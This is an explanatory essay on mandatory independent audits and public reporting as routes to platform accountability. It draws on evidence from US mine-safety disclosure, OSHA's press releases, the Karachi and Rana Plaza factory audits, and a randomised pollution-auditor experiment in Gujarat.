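# Mandatory independent audits and public reporting as a route to platform accountability

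## What audit and reporting duties are meant to do

Audit and reporting duties legally require a company to measure how its products or operations affect people, to report the results, and often to let an outside body check them. The company still decides individual cases itself. Governments have long used such duties in food safety, company finance, mining and aviation. Since about 2018 they have also been commonly proposed for online platforms, which include social networks, search engines, marketplaces, and the apps through which drivers and couriers find work. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023 both contain them. In the United States, the proposals extend beyond social media. NELP (2025), from the workers' rights group National Employment Law Project, describes a bill that would let the Department of Labor demand disclosures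 from app-work companies and let workers sue over violations.

The classic argument for disclosure comes from Louis Brandeis, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, who wrote in 1914, with bankers in mind, that "sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants". *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2024), a *Harvard Law Review* article on a Senate bill of that name, recounts that Brandeis thought published figures would help investors judge how safe an investment was. Someone whose friends and customers are all on one social network cannot leave it as easily as an investor who dislikes the figures can decline to buy, so most recent proposals for platforms add outside checks, a regulator or penalties to publication.

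### Why single decisions hide the pattern

The law often regulates companies through decision-specific statutes. Each covers one kind of decision, such as hiring, lending or removing a post, and people who think the company decided wrongly can complain, appeal or sue. This works fairly well when decisions are few and each one matters a lot, but a large platform makes millions of decisions, most of which are defensible individually.

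The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has made the best-known case against relying on individual review. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), she argued that content moderation, the enforcement of a platform's rules on what users may post, will always involve error at the scale of large platforms, so the useful questions are which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she called the usual remedy, giving individual users ever more appeal rights, "accountability theatre". A review of that article, published in the online legal journal Jotwell, explains that a moderator can restore one post without changing the training and design that produced the mistake. Individual appeals can therefore leave structural harm in place, meaning harm that comes from how a system is designed or run and that shows in patterns across many cases.

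Drury, Mejia-Canales and Harriss (2024) pointed out in *Submission to the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* that Australia's online safety regulator could order a platform to take down abusive material within 24 or 48 hours, but its expectations about how platforms should design their services were largely voluntary and unenforceable.

American law gives lawmakers a further reason to look beyond individual decisions. Section 230 of the Communications Act shields platforms from liability for most unlawful content that users post. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) notes that this protection applies even after someone has told the platform about the content. A duty to measure and report applies to a platform's own conduct and doesn't make it liable for users' posts, so supporters hope to impose it without revisiting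 that immunity.

### An invented example

Suppose a platform has 200,000 accounts in two groups, say speakers of a majority and a minority language. All the figures here are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 160,000 | 40,000 |
| Suspensions | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrongful suspensions | 800 | 800 |
| Wrongful, as a share of suspensions | 20% | 20% |
| Wrongful, as a share of all accounts | 0.5% | 2% |

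A member of group B is four times as likely to lose an account by mistake, but the people who handle complaints would not notice. If a quarter of the wrongly suspended users complain, the platform receives 200 complaints from each group. If members of group B complain less often, perhaps because the complaint form exists only in the majority language, group B will even seem better treated. The overall rate, 1,600 accounts in 200,000 or 0.8%, does not show the gap either. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has similarly noted that a low overall level of harmful content can coexist with repeated exposure among children or other vulnerable users.

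To find the gap, an auditor needs the total number of accounts in each group, including those that were never suspended, and a record of every suspension, including those that nobody appealed. The auditor also needs a way to sort accounts into groups, which can be difficult because a platform may not record the relevant trait and may have good privacy reasons for not doing so. Finally, the auditor needs a fresh judgement of which suspensions were wrong. One way to get this is to draw 500 suspensions at random from each group and have reviewers check them against the platform's rules without knowing which group they came from. If 100 in each sample are mistakes, the estimate is 800 mistaken suspensions per group, with a margin of error of less than 150 either way, which is far too small to hide a fourfold difference.

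Voluntary reporting standards have required less than this. The Santa Clara Principles, which academics and free-expression advocates drew up in 2018, call for platforms to report how many posts and accounts they flag, remove or suspend, broken down by category, source and location. A platform that followed them could publish the two figures of 4,000 and omit both the mistakes and the account totals.

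The choice of measure matters as much as access to the data. One suspension in five is wrong in both groups, so the platform could truthfully report that it is equally accurate for everyone. Whether it passes an audit then depends on the audit criteria, the specific tests an auditor uses to decide whether a company has met a legal duty. Group B also has proportionally more *correct* suspensions, 8% of accounts against 2%, but the figures don't show why. The cause might be more rule-breaking, closer policing or a bad language filter, and a regulator could use the audit to decide where to investigate.

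### Six kinds of duty and power

Debates about platforms often fail to distinguish between instruments that have different purposes. A disclosure duty is a legal duty to publish stated information, with no duty to act on it. The invented platform, for example, might have to publish a yearly count of suspensions. Modern slavery statements are a pure example of disclosure. The UK government's *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act 2015* explains that a large company must state each year what steps it has taken against slavery in its business and supply chains. A due diligence duty goes further by requiring a company to look for risks and take reasonable steps against them. The platform would have to check whether its mistakes fall more heavily on some users and, if so, take reasonable steps to correct that.

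An incident report is a notice to an authority about a particular harmful event, known or suspected. If a faulty filter locked 10,000 accounts overnight, the platform would have to report that event to the regulator, whatever its yearly averages. Aviation has the most developed system of this kind, and it is largely confidential. PA Consulting's *Transparency in the Regulation of Online Safety* (2021), an Ofcom-commissioned study, describes how Britain's Civil Aviation Authority withholds such reports from the press and the public, even in response to freedom-of-information requests, because people who fear punishment or bad publicity may hide their mistakes.

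A transparency notice is a regulator's order that a company answer set questions about its systems. The regulator could ask the invented platform for the figures it had left out, which were account totals and restored accounts by language, but would still depend on the company's answers. In a government inspection, officials themselves examine records, systems or premises.

In an independent audit, an outside body checks a company's conduct or claims against a stated standard. The auditor may find that the company complies or that it does not, or may issue a disclaimer of opinion, meaning that it reaches no conclusion on a point. The Digital Services Act requires a yearly audit of each very large online platform and search engine. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated for the strictest duties. Those duties include assessing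 and reducing systemic risks, which the Act describes as risks to rights, safety, health or public debate that stem from a service's design or use. Britain's Online Safety Act provides for more occasional checks, and Terzis and colleagues explain that Ofcom can call for a "skilled person's report", in which an expert it has named or approved examines a provider, or carry out inspections and audits itself.

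### Two older models

The British plan for platforms came out of workplace safety law. Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, who had worked on regulation inside the British government, began publishing it in early 2018 through the Carnegie UK Trust, a charity. Woods (2018), in *A proposal for harm reduction in social media*, pointed to the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which places a duty of care on almost all employers instead of setting detailed rules for everything they do. A duty of care is a general obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Carnegie UK's *Reducing harm in social media through a duty of care* justifies borrowing it on the grounds that so many different things happen in offices, pubs and parks that nobody could write a rule for each, and that social media is at least as varied.

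*Online harm reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019) added a method from pollution control. The regulator consults companies, users and victims, then chooses tests for measuring a harm. The company faces the tests, spends money to reduce the measured level, and faces them again. If the level does not fall, or the company refuses to cooperate, the regulator can impose sanctions, including large fines set as a share of turnover. Under the proposal, individuals could not sue for a breach, because the regulator's task was to deal with faults in the system. The proposal inspired the Online Safety Act, but little of its simplicity survived. Terzis and colleagues count 20 sections in the draft that Woods and Perrin wrote with Maeve Walsh, and 241 in the Act.

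The other model was anti-trafficking disclosure. PA Consulting studied the Modern Slavery Act for Ofcom to look for lessons and found mostly warnings. It reported that a lack of penalties had led to widespread poor practice and that naming and shaming had not influenced consumers. It recommended real enforcement and standard indicators that every company must report. Hess (2023), writing about American supply-chain law, concluded that companies had come to treat disclosure as an end in itself, disconnected from their operations, and that legislators should require due diligence instead.

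Neither model gave private auditors the central role they now have in EU law. *Online Harms* (2020), from the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, was an early proposal to do so. It called for platforms to submit yearly independent audits of their transparency reports and the procedures behind them, and compared this with three alternatives. A permanent inspectorate would scrutinise platforms closely but would need many staff and might threaten free expression. Powers to demand information suited particular investigations but did not provide continuous oversight. Self-reporting was cheap but unverified. Audit seemed the best compromise, chiefly because a regulator could hardly hire enough skilled people to keep up with the largest technology companies.

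### From a report to a change in conduct

Any of these duties can help the users in group B only if several conditions are met. The duty has to cover the firms that cause the harm, and those firms have to measure the right thing, which in the example is mistakes per account in each group. Someone has to check the measurement. The result has to be public, or at least reach a body able to use it, as in aviation. Someone with power over the company, whether a regulator, a court or an investor, has to react. Finally, the company has to do the harder work of changing its conduct, not just its paperwork.

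Research on older disclosure laws suggests that this chain may break. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analysed eighteen policies in the United States and elsewhere and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was supposed to serve. *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung, Graham and Fagotto, 2006) examined eight major policies and concluded that disclosure works only when users routinely consult the information when they choose and companies routinely respond to those choices.

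Few people consult a moderation report before they open an account, so public reporting alone may put little pressure on platforms. Case studies of environmental rules in *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the *California Law Review*, suggest that persuasion and market pressure do little to change conduct, and that disclosure rules backed by legal mechanisms show the most promise. This evidence concerns pollution and may not fully apply to platforms, but if customers cannot easily leave a platform, legal consequences ought to matter more there.

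PA Consulting noted in 2021 that nobody audited the platforms' voluntary reports, so readers could not confirm their accuracy. Zornetta (2026) describes a long-standing criticism that such reports serve public relations more than accountability, and argues that disclosure must be independently verifiable to mean much. Even a verified report may change nothing if the penalties for ignoring it are small. Ferguson, Mehta and Raman (2025), in *To Create Transparency Regulation for Digital Platforms*, warn that companies may treat penalties as an operating cost. They contrast this with the EU's air passenger rights rules, which they consider effective because compensation is a substantial expense for airlines.

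### Audit-washing

The main doubt about audits is that they can make bad practice look acceptable, which critics call audit-washing. This could happen at the invented platform without anyone lying. If the criterion is that at least 80% of suspensions hold up on review, the platform passes and the auditor signs off, but the fourfold gap between the groups remains. Users and officials may then be worse off than with no audit, because an open question now looks settled.

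Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that internal auditing of artificial intelligence "easily becomes safety-washing", that external auditing is better but needs credible standards, and that industry-led standards lack credibility and can undermine other efforts. Terzis and colleagues argue that much of the danger comes from who writes the tests and who hires the auditor. Under the EU rules, the audited company proposes the first version of its own benchmarks and may hire the firm that already audits its accounts. Terzis and colleagues doubt that a large accounting firm would lightly publish a damning report on a client like Meta or Google. The general name for this problem is audit capture, in which an auditor's dependence on the company it audits softens its findings.

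The Tony Blair Institute recognised the conflict of interest and proposed that the regulator register the auditors, set their standards, monitor how much other business they do with their clients, and keep its own powers to investigate. It also insisted that a failed audit must have consequences for a company beyond damage to its reputation. These safeguards would help, but they are in tension with the institute's reason for wanting auditors, which was that the regulator could not recruit enough experts. Judging an audit takes fewer people than conducting one, but they still need enough expertise to notice that 80% was the wrong test.

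## Publishing safety records in American mines and workplaces

The best evidence that publicity can change what companies do comes from workplace safety in the United States. Between 2009 and 2010, the federal government began two policies that more widely publicized violations its inspectors had already found. Neither policy added a fine. Economists later compared the affected workplaces with similar ones outside each policy and found that safety had improved.

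### Safety citations in financial reports

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. The mine's owner, Massey Energy, was a listed company that had boasted of its safety record. That July, Congress included a mine-safety clause, section 1503, in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks and financial markets. *Wall Street reforms will open mining companies' safety records* (2011), published by the workplace-safety magazine ISHN, reports the AFL-CIO union federation's view that companies like Massey would now find it difficult to hide their records from shareholders.

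Section 1503 covers companies that operate mines, directly or through a subsidiary, and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. According to SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), these companies must list safety violations, proposed penalties, related legal actions and deaths in their regular financial reports. They must also file a Form 8-K, the form for urgent news to investors, when they receive certain orders from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal mine inspectorate. The most serious is an imminent danger order, which an inspector issues when miners must leave an area at once. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that companies had to give the figures for each mine and include penalties they were still contesting.

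MSHA already published these records on its website, so investors could have looked them up. The law only moved the information to a place where investors were more likely to see it. This makes it an unusually clean test of publicity, since any effect must come from a change in who noticed the facts, not from new facts.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compares mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners do not. The same inspectorate enforces the same safety law at both, but only SEC-reporting owners had to start disclosing safety records in their financial reports. The paper measures how much safety changed in each group after that requirement began and subtracts one change from the other. This removes the effect of anything common to all mines, such as coal prices or a stricter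 inspectorate. A simple before-and-after count would be close to useless, because the numbers also change for other reasons. MSHA's *By the Numbers FY 1978-2025* shows that citations and orders at coal mines fell from 45,635 in 2019 to 31,175 in 2020, when the disclosure requirement had not changed.

Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the disclosing mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. Counting citations per hour matters because a mine could otherwise look safer just because inspectors had spent less time there. Mine operators report injuries themselves, so a fall in injuries alone might have meant that managers had stopped reporting some of them. The similar fall in citations, which inspectors write, makes that explanation less likely.

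Productivity fell as safety improved. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from the business school where most of the research team worked, puts the drop at 0.9% relative to mines without the duty. Extra safety work takes up miners' time, so the drop is some evidence that the companies changed how they worked and not only how they kept records.

The median share-price reaction to a citation was 1.4 percentage points more negative when it appeared in a Form 8-K as well as on MSHA's website than when it appeared on the website alone. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings more than twice as much after an imminent danger order if the company had disclosed it on the form, and funds devoted to socially responsible investing reacted especially strongly. The researchers called SEC filings "effectively the billboards of the financial community". An earlier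 draft of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, estimated that disclosing an imminent danger order reduced a company's value by 0.39% on average, or almost $20 million for a company worth $5 billion.

The comparison assumes that the two groups of mines would have followed the same trend without the law. That may not hold, because the Upper Big Branch disaster struck a listed company only months before the duty began and may have frightened other listed owners into taking more care anyway. The share-price results make the disclosure explanation more plausible, but they can't show how much of the 11% is due to disclosure.

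Critics have mostly objected to using securities disclosure for this purpose. In *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the law professor Karen Woody argued that the duty misses every mine whose owner does not report to the SEC, and that it stretches "materiality", the principle that companies should disclose what matters to investors. *How Dodd–Frank Mandated Disclosures Harm, Rather than Protect, Investors* (Burton, 2016), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, opposed the duty along with the Act's other social disclosures. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (2022), Hans Christensen, the mine study's lead author, also warned against generalising and called a wider mandate for environmental and social disclosure premature. He noted that most supporters of disclosure on climate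 change and on conflict minerals, the subject of Dodd-Frank's section 1502, had first wanted direct intervention and probably settled for disclosure because it met the least political resistance.

### Press releases about large fines

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces safety law in most other American workplaces, used publicity more bluntly. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever the fines from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade magazines. David Michaels, who soon became head of the agency, called this "regulation by shaming".

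In April 2009 OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275, which was above the $40,000 cutoff that the regional office already used for press releases. OSHA's press release suggested that the plant had not made safety part of its culture, and it listed faults such as missing guardrails and flexible cords in place of fixed wiring. The local paper ran the story the same day.

The economist Matthew Johnson, in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), used the cutoff to measure how such stories affected other employers. Simply comparing shamed companies with the rest would mislead, because the shamed ones are by design the worst offenders. But an employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, and only the first was due for a press release. Johnson therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. He took fines within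 $10,000 of the cutoff and looked at what inspectors found over the next three years at neighbouring workplaces in the same sector, whose managers were the most likely to have read the story.

This comparison would fail if someone had pushed fines to one side of the cutoff. In a full draft of the article, Johnson (2017) explains that OSHA never announced the cutoff publicly, so employers had little reason to bargain for a fine just below it, and fines do not bunch unusually there. Publicity might also change which workplaces get inspected, for example by prompting more workers to complain, so Johnson measured compliance with inspections that OSHA had not begun in response to an accident or a complaint.

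A press release about a workplace's fine led to 1.7 fewer violations per inspection at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. This was a fall of 73%, which implies a drop from about 2.3 violations to about 0.6. Inspections triggered by serious accidents also became rarer, so the change was not confined to paperwork. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%, so a press release apparently had a larger effect on nearby workplaces than an inspection had on the workplace inspected.

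The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Regional offices followed the rule loosely, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points, which makes the estimate of its size imprecise.

Johnson's most quoted figure, that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release, needs similar care. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, says the effect weakens with distance but persists up to 50 kilometres away. Johnson told the magazine Safety+Health that "there were some assumptions" behind the 210, and started from the roughly 311 inspections of same-industry workplaces that follow within that radius. The figure therefore combines improvements at a large number of employers, many of them far from the one in the news. The 2017 draft gave a deliberately conservative figure of at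 least 40, which would still be a remarkably large effect for one press release.

Employers may have responded because the stories reminded managers that OSHA issues fines, or because they feared what their own workers would do. Johnson tested these explanations by comparing places with strong and weak trade unions, measured by the share of workers in unions in each county and by whether the state had a "right-to-work" law, which weakens unions. After a release about a neighbour, employers improved substantially where unions were strong, even if their own staff had no union, but did not improve where unions were weak. A reminder about fines should have worked in both places. Union strength may reflect other local differences, so this is not proof, but it fits the view that a story about safety mattered when workers could use it to demand better conditions or higher pay.

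Business customers could also punish violators. Duke's Sanford School gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after a press release about its violations. It also reports that company lawyers told OSHA's former director their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

### What happened to the two policies

No law required OSHA's policy, so it was easy to abandon. The construction magazine ENR reported that the agency stopped issuing enforcement press releases early in the first Trump administration. OSHA later resumed them and still names employers, but not often. The agency's own list, *News Releases*, contains about 25 announcements of safety violations or settlements at named employers for 2025 and about 27 for 2026 up to late August. By comparison, in Johnson's data for 2009 to 2013, about 1% of some 150,000 inspections ended in fines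 above the cutoff, or around 300 possible press releases a year. The fines given in the 2026 headlines range from $174,000 to $3.5 million, although most headlines give no figure.

OSHA also has fewer inspections and fines to publicise. ISHN's *Workplace safety news* (2026) reports figures from Senator Elizabeth Warren showing that inspections fell by about 20%, from 29,229 between April and September 2024 to 23,531 in the same months of 2025. Insurance Journal (2026) adds that the agency issued 42% fewer fines for severe violations. According to Mondaq's *Fewer OSHA Inspections Causing Alarm*, OSHA's head replied that the agency had lost more than 180 inspectors and aimed to fill 180 posts. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) had already identified the decline of unions and local newspapers as other threats to the policy, though Johnson suggested there that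 social media might partly replace the newspapers.

The mine-safety duty has lasted better because Congress wrote it into law. Companies still file the figures, as in a 2024 report by the building-materials company CRH, available on the filings site CapEdge. However, the SEC can change the timing and format. *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Option* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes a May 2026 proposal to let companies report every six months instead of every quarter, with the same contents, so some mine-safety figures could reach investors later. *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, lists moving mine safety from the quarterly report to a separate filing as a possible reform. Christensen and colleagues found that the effect depended on where the figures were published, so moving them to a form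 that few people open could undo it, though a move to Form 8-K, which investors watch, might do no harm. The SEC's November proposal on disclosure, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would not change the mine-safety rule.

### Would publicity work on a platform?

Both policies had advantages that a platform law might lack. Government inspectors established the facts, using legal powers to enter the workplace, and the company neither chose nor paid them. The results were easy to count and compare. Investors, workers or customers who learned of the results could penalize the company.

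Nobody routinely inspects a social network this way. Anyone walking past can see a missing guardrail, but a ranking system, which decides what each user sees and in what order, produces a different feed for every user and may change from week to week. The company holds the records that would reveal a pattern, and it usually decides how to summarise them. Officials can partly get around this. They could set up test accounts that pose as 13-year-olds and record what the system recommends, though this shows only what happens to those accounts, not to real users. For moderation, they could review a random sample of suspensions, as in the example of the two language groups. Either method would be closer to a mine inspection than a company's transparency report is, but a regulator would need staff and access to the raw data.

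Counting is easier for moderation than for ranking. MSHA can express injuries per 200,000 hours worked, so a small quarry can be compared fairly with a huge coal mine. The nearest equivalent for a platform would be wrongful suspensions per thousand accounts. The number of posts removed is a more common statistic but a poor substitute, because a rise can mean more abuse, better detection or stricter rules. Figures from two platforms with different rules may also look comparable when they aren't. Ranking often has no agreed violation to count. Safety law specifies where a guardrail must be, but laws rarely specify how many videos about extreme dieting a feed may show a teenager in an evening. One such video may be harmless although two hundred may be harmful, so a regulator would first have to define the harm and set a threshold. Companies would then have an incentive to stay just under it.

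It is also doubtful that anyone would punish a platform for bad figures. Investors have reason to dislike a dangerous mine, because an accident can stop production and bring lawsuits. But a feed that keeps teenagers watching late into the night may raise revenue, and shareholders who learn of it could be pleased unless they also expect fines or a loss of advertisers. Advertisers are a social network's closest equivalent to the flavouring company's big customer, but a network that sells advertising to millions of small businesses can afford to lose a few large ones. Users are numerous and mostly unorganised, and they cannot easily leave. Drivers and couriers who work through apps are more like the workers in Johnson's study, because unfair account closures directly threaten their income. His findings suggest that publishing a pattern of such closures would achieve little where these workers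 have no union or similar organisation.

Publicity about one platform would also reach fewer comparable companies. One OSHA press release had such a large total effect because hundreds of similar employers operated nearby, and inspectors could never have visited them all. There are only a few very large platforms, and their managers probably hear about a rival's troubles already. Publicity about one might well influence the others, but it couldn't replace hundreds of inspections.

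## Factory audits and the question of who pays the auditor

Government inspectors gathered the facts that the American mine and workplace policies publicised, but in the global clothing trade private companies do much of the inspecting. A European retailer usually wants some proof of decent conditions at a factory it buys from in Karachi or Dhaka. The factory supplies it by passing a social audit, a private check of wages, hours, safety and other working conditions. The factory often hires the auditor itself. Two disasters within eight months showed that passing such an audit could be weak proof of decent conditions, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India gives the best evidence of why.

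### The fire at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 workers at Ali Enterprises, a Karachi factory that mostly made jeans for the German discount retailer KiK. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a labour standard that includes health and safety. The *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, published by the labour rights network Clean Clothes Campaign, reports that a federal inquiry found no fire alarms in the building, both second-floor exits permanently locked, and grids over the windows.

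Social Accountability International (SAI), a non-profit body in New York, wrote the SA8000 standard, and an SAI affiliate licensed companies to certify factories. One of them, RINA, an Italian company that began as an inspector of ships, issued the factory's certificate but never visited it. A Pakistani firm, RI&CA, carried out the inspection between 25 June and 5 July. Pakistan Today's *Safety Last*, which carries the text of a New York Times investigation by Walsh and Greenhouse (2012), reports that RI&CA's inspections led to 118 SA8000 certificates in Pakistan between 2007 and 2012. Bureau Veritas, a larger auditing company, awarded 46 there over a period twice as long.

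Pakistan's commerce ministry offered factories up to 400,000 rupees, about $4,100, towards the cost of an SA8000 inspection, but paid only if the factory passed. The subsidy probably made auditors more dependent on their clients, because an auditor who failed a factory also left it with the full bill. Public money is often proposed as a way to reduce that dependence.

RINA defended the certificate by arguing that the factory had met the standard when it was audited and that conditions had changed in the two months before the fire. Another inspector's account makes this hard to accept. Abdulrauf Shaikh, who inspected the factory for a European clothing company that was considering buying from it, told the reporters that he had found a locked fire exit on each visit, in 2010, 2011 and July 2012. The audit report might settle the question, but RINA refused to release it, citing confidentiality.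 Survivors also said that managers had made them lie to auditors under threat of dismissal, so even an honest auditor might have learned little from the workers.

Secrecy also hindered the victims' families after the fire. *Responsibility Outsourced*, a 2013 AFL-CIO report, explains that they needed to know which brands had bought from the factory so that they could ask those brands for compensation. SAI refused to name any, again citing confidentiality. Campaigners identified KiK from clothing labels photographed in the debris.

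The AFL-CIO also describes a case in Guatemala where talking to an auditor was dangerous. WRAP, another certification scheme, certified the Avandia clothing factory from 2005 until January 2011, although the US government had publicly documented that the factory illegally fired workers who tried to form a union. In October 2010, WRAP's auditor came to consider a renewal and interviewed workers inside the factory. One woman described the firings and threats, and within a week she received a written death threat that mentioned the auditors. The AFL-CIO is hardly neutral about factories that resist unions, but it is right that auditors who want workers to speak freely have to meet them somewhere their managers can't watch.

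### The audits at Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,130 people. The German company TÜV Rheinland had audited one of the factories, Phantom Apparel, in June 2012. According to 3BL Media's *Clean Clothes Campaign pushes for further Rana Plaza disclosure*, TÜV Rheinland was appointed through the Business Social Compliance Initiative, an industry auditing scheme.

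TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* (2018) stresses that the company examined working conditions on a single floor and that the building's structure was not part of the job. That is a fair description of a social audit, since an auditor who checks pay records can't be expected to calculate the strength of concrete columns. However, the complainants in a case summarised by OECD Watch allege that the audit report described the building's construction quality as good. If so, the auditor gave a reassuring opinion on something they had no duty to examine. *More for show than safety*, from the Berlin human rights law centre ECCHR, adds that the report failed to note child labour, which a social audit is supposed to catch.

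The two disasters therefore involved different faults. Fire safety was within the scope of the SA8000 audit in Karachi, and the auditor either missed the danger or left it out. The danger at Rana Plaza was mostly outside the audit scope. A more independent auditor would be more likely to report a locked exit, but might still not check the columns unless the instructions changed. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry* points out that decisions about an audit's design often seem technical but are also choices about scope. Whoever commissions the audit usually makes these decisions, and can therefore influence the result without asking anyone to lie.

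### What the legal claims achieved

Victims and campaigners struggled to hold the auditors responsible. In 2018 a group of Pakistani and European organisations complained about RINA to Italy's National Contact Point. This government office mediates disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies but cannot award damages. OECD records show that the two sides met for mediation in 2019 and that the complainants signed the resulting settlement, but RINA refused to sign. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* says that the agreement would have led to payments to the families and required RINA to improve its auditing. In December 2020 the Contact Point could only recommend that RINA make a "humanitarian gesture", without implying liability.

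The complaint against TÜV Rheinland went to the equivalent German office in 2016 and ended in 2018 with a statement that both sides cited in their favour. TÜV Rheinland announced that it had been "exonerated", because the office accepted that the building's structure had not been part of the audit. Human Rights Watch's *Germany paved way revamping social audits Italy should follow* (2018) treated the same findings as evidence that social audits were full of problems. Both readings can be right, since an auditor may fulfil its contract and still produce a report of little use to workers.

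Court cases did no better. *Certified safety or reckless reports* (2018), a commentary on auditor liability, mentions an Italian criminal inquiry into the Ali Enterprises certificate and a Canadian damages claim over Bureau Veritas's audit at Rana Plaza. Ontario's Court of Appeal ended the Canadian claim in December 2018. In 2020, a Karachi court convicted two men of arson and gave life sentences to four gatekeepers at the Ali Enterprises factory. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* reports that the owners received no sentence. Arson would not explain why people couldn't get out of the factory.

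The buyer, KiK, made the largest payment. In 2016, after years of campaigning and mediation by the International Labour Organization, it agreed to pay a further $5.15 million, bringing its total to about $5.9 million. Neither RINA nor SAI had paid the families anything by the time Clean Clothes Campaign compiled its timeline. KiK had a brand to protect and customers who could read about the case, whereas RINA's customers were companies that wanted certificates.

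### An experiment with pollution auditors

These disasters do not prove that auditors failed because of who paid them. The auditors may simply have been careless, and nobody knows how many certified factories were safe. To isolate the effect of how auditors are selected and paid, researchers have to change the auditors' incentives at some sites, leave them unchanged at others, and measure actual conditions at both.

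Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factory audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited three times a year for about a day, measured the pollutants in the plant's air and water discharges, and reported to the state's pollution control board. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

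The rules already included the kinds of safeguards that lawmakers still propose. Auditors had to have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off a firm for false reports. Even so, the regulators, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

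The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left 240 in the existing one.

| | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random, by the researchers |
| Source of the fee | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
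| Re-checks that auditors knew about | None | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |

Staff from independent engineering colleges did the re-checks, which the researchers called backchecks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Late in the second year, they made similar visits to a sample of plants in the existing system, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

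The bonus for accuracy depended on a score. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the backcheck reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings of that pollutant vary. A score of zero meant perfect agreement. If an auditor reported 28 milligrams per litre for a water pollutant, just under the legal limit of 30, and the backcheck found 130, a standard deviation of about 200 would give a score of (28 − 130) ÷ 200, or roughly −0.5. The researchers averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

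### What the auditors reported, and what the plants did

Under the existing system, auditors mostly reported readings that would cause no trouble. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, but the figure in the backchecks was 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the backcheck readings. Readings far below the limit might have looked suspicious, and failing a plant would have displeased the client.

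Across all pollutants, auditors in the existing system reported readings as compliant 29 percentage points more often than was found in backchecks. In the reformed system, the gap fell by some 80%, to about 5 points. These are shares of readings, not plants, because each audit covered several pollutants. Some false reporting continued under the reform, with 39% of the auditors' particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of backcheck readings.

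Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked in both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading when it worked under the new rules. This is the most telling result in the study because the firm's general honesty and competence stayed the same while its incentives changed, so the difference can't be explained by honest auditors being keener to join the reformed system.

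A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average is also sensitive to a few extremely dirty plants. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

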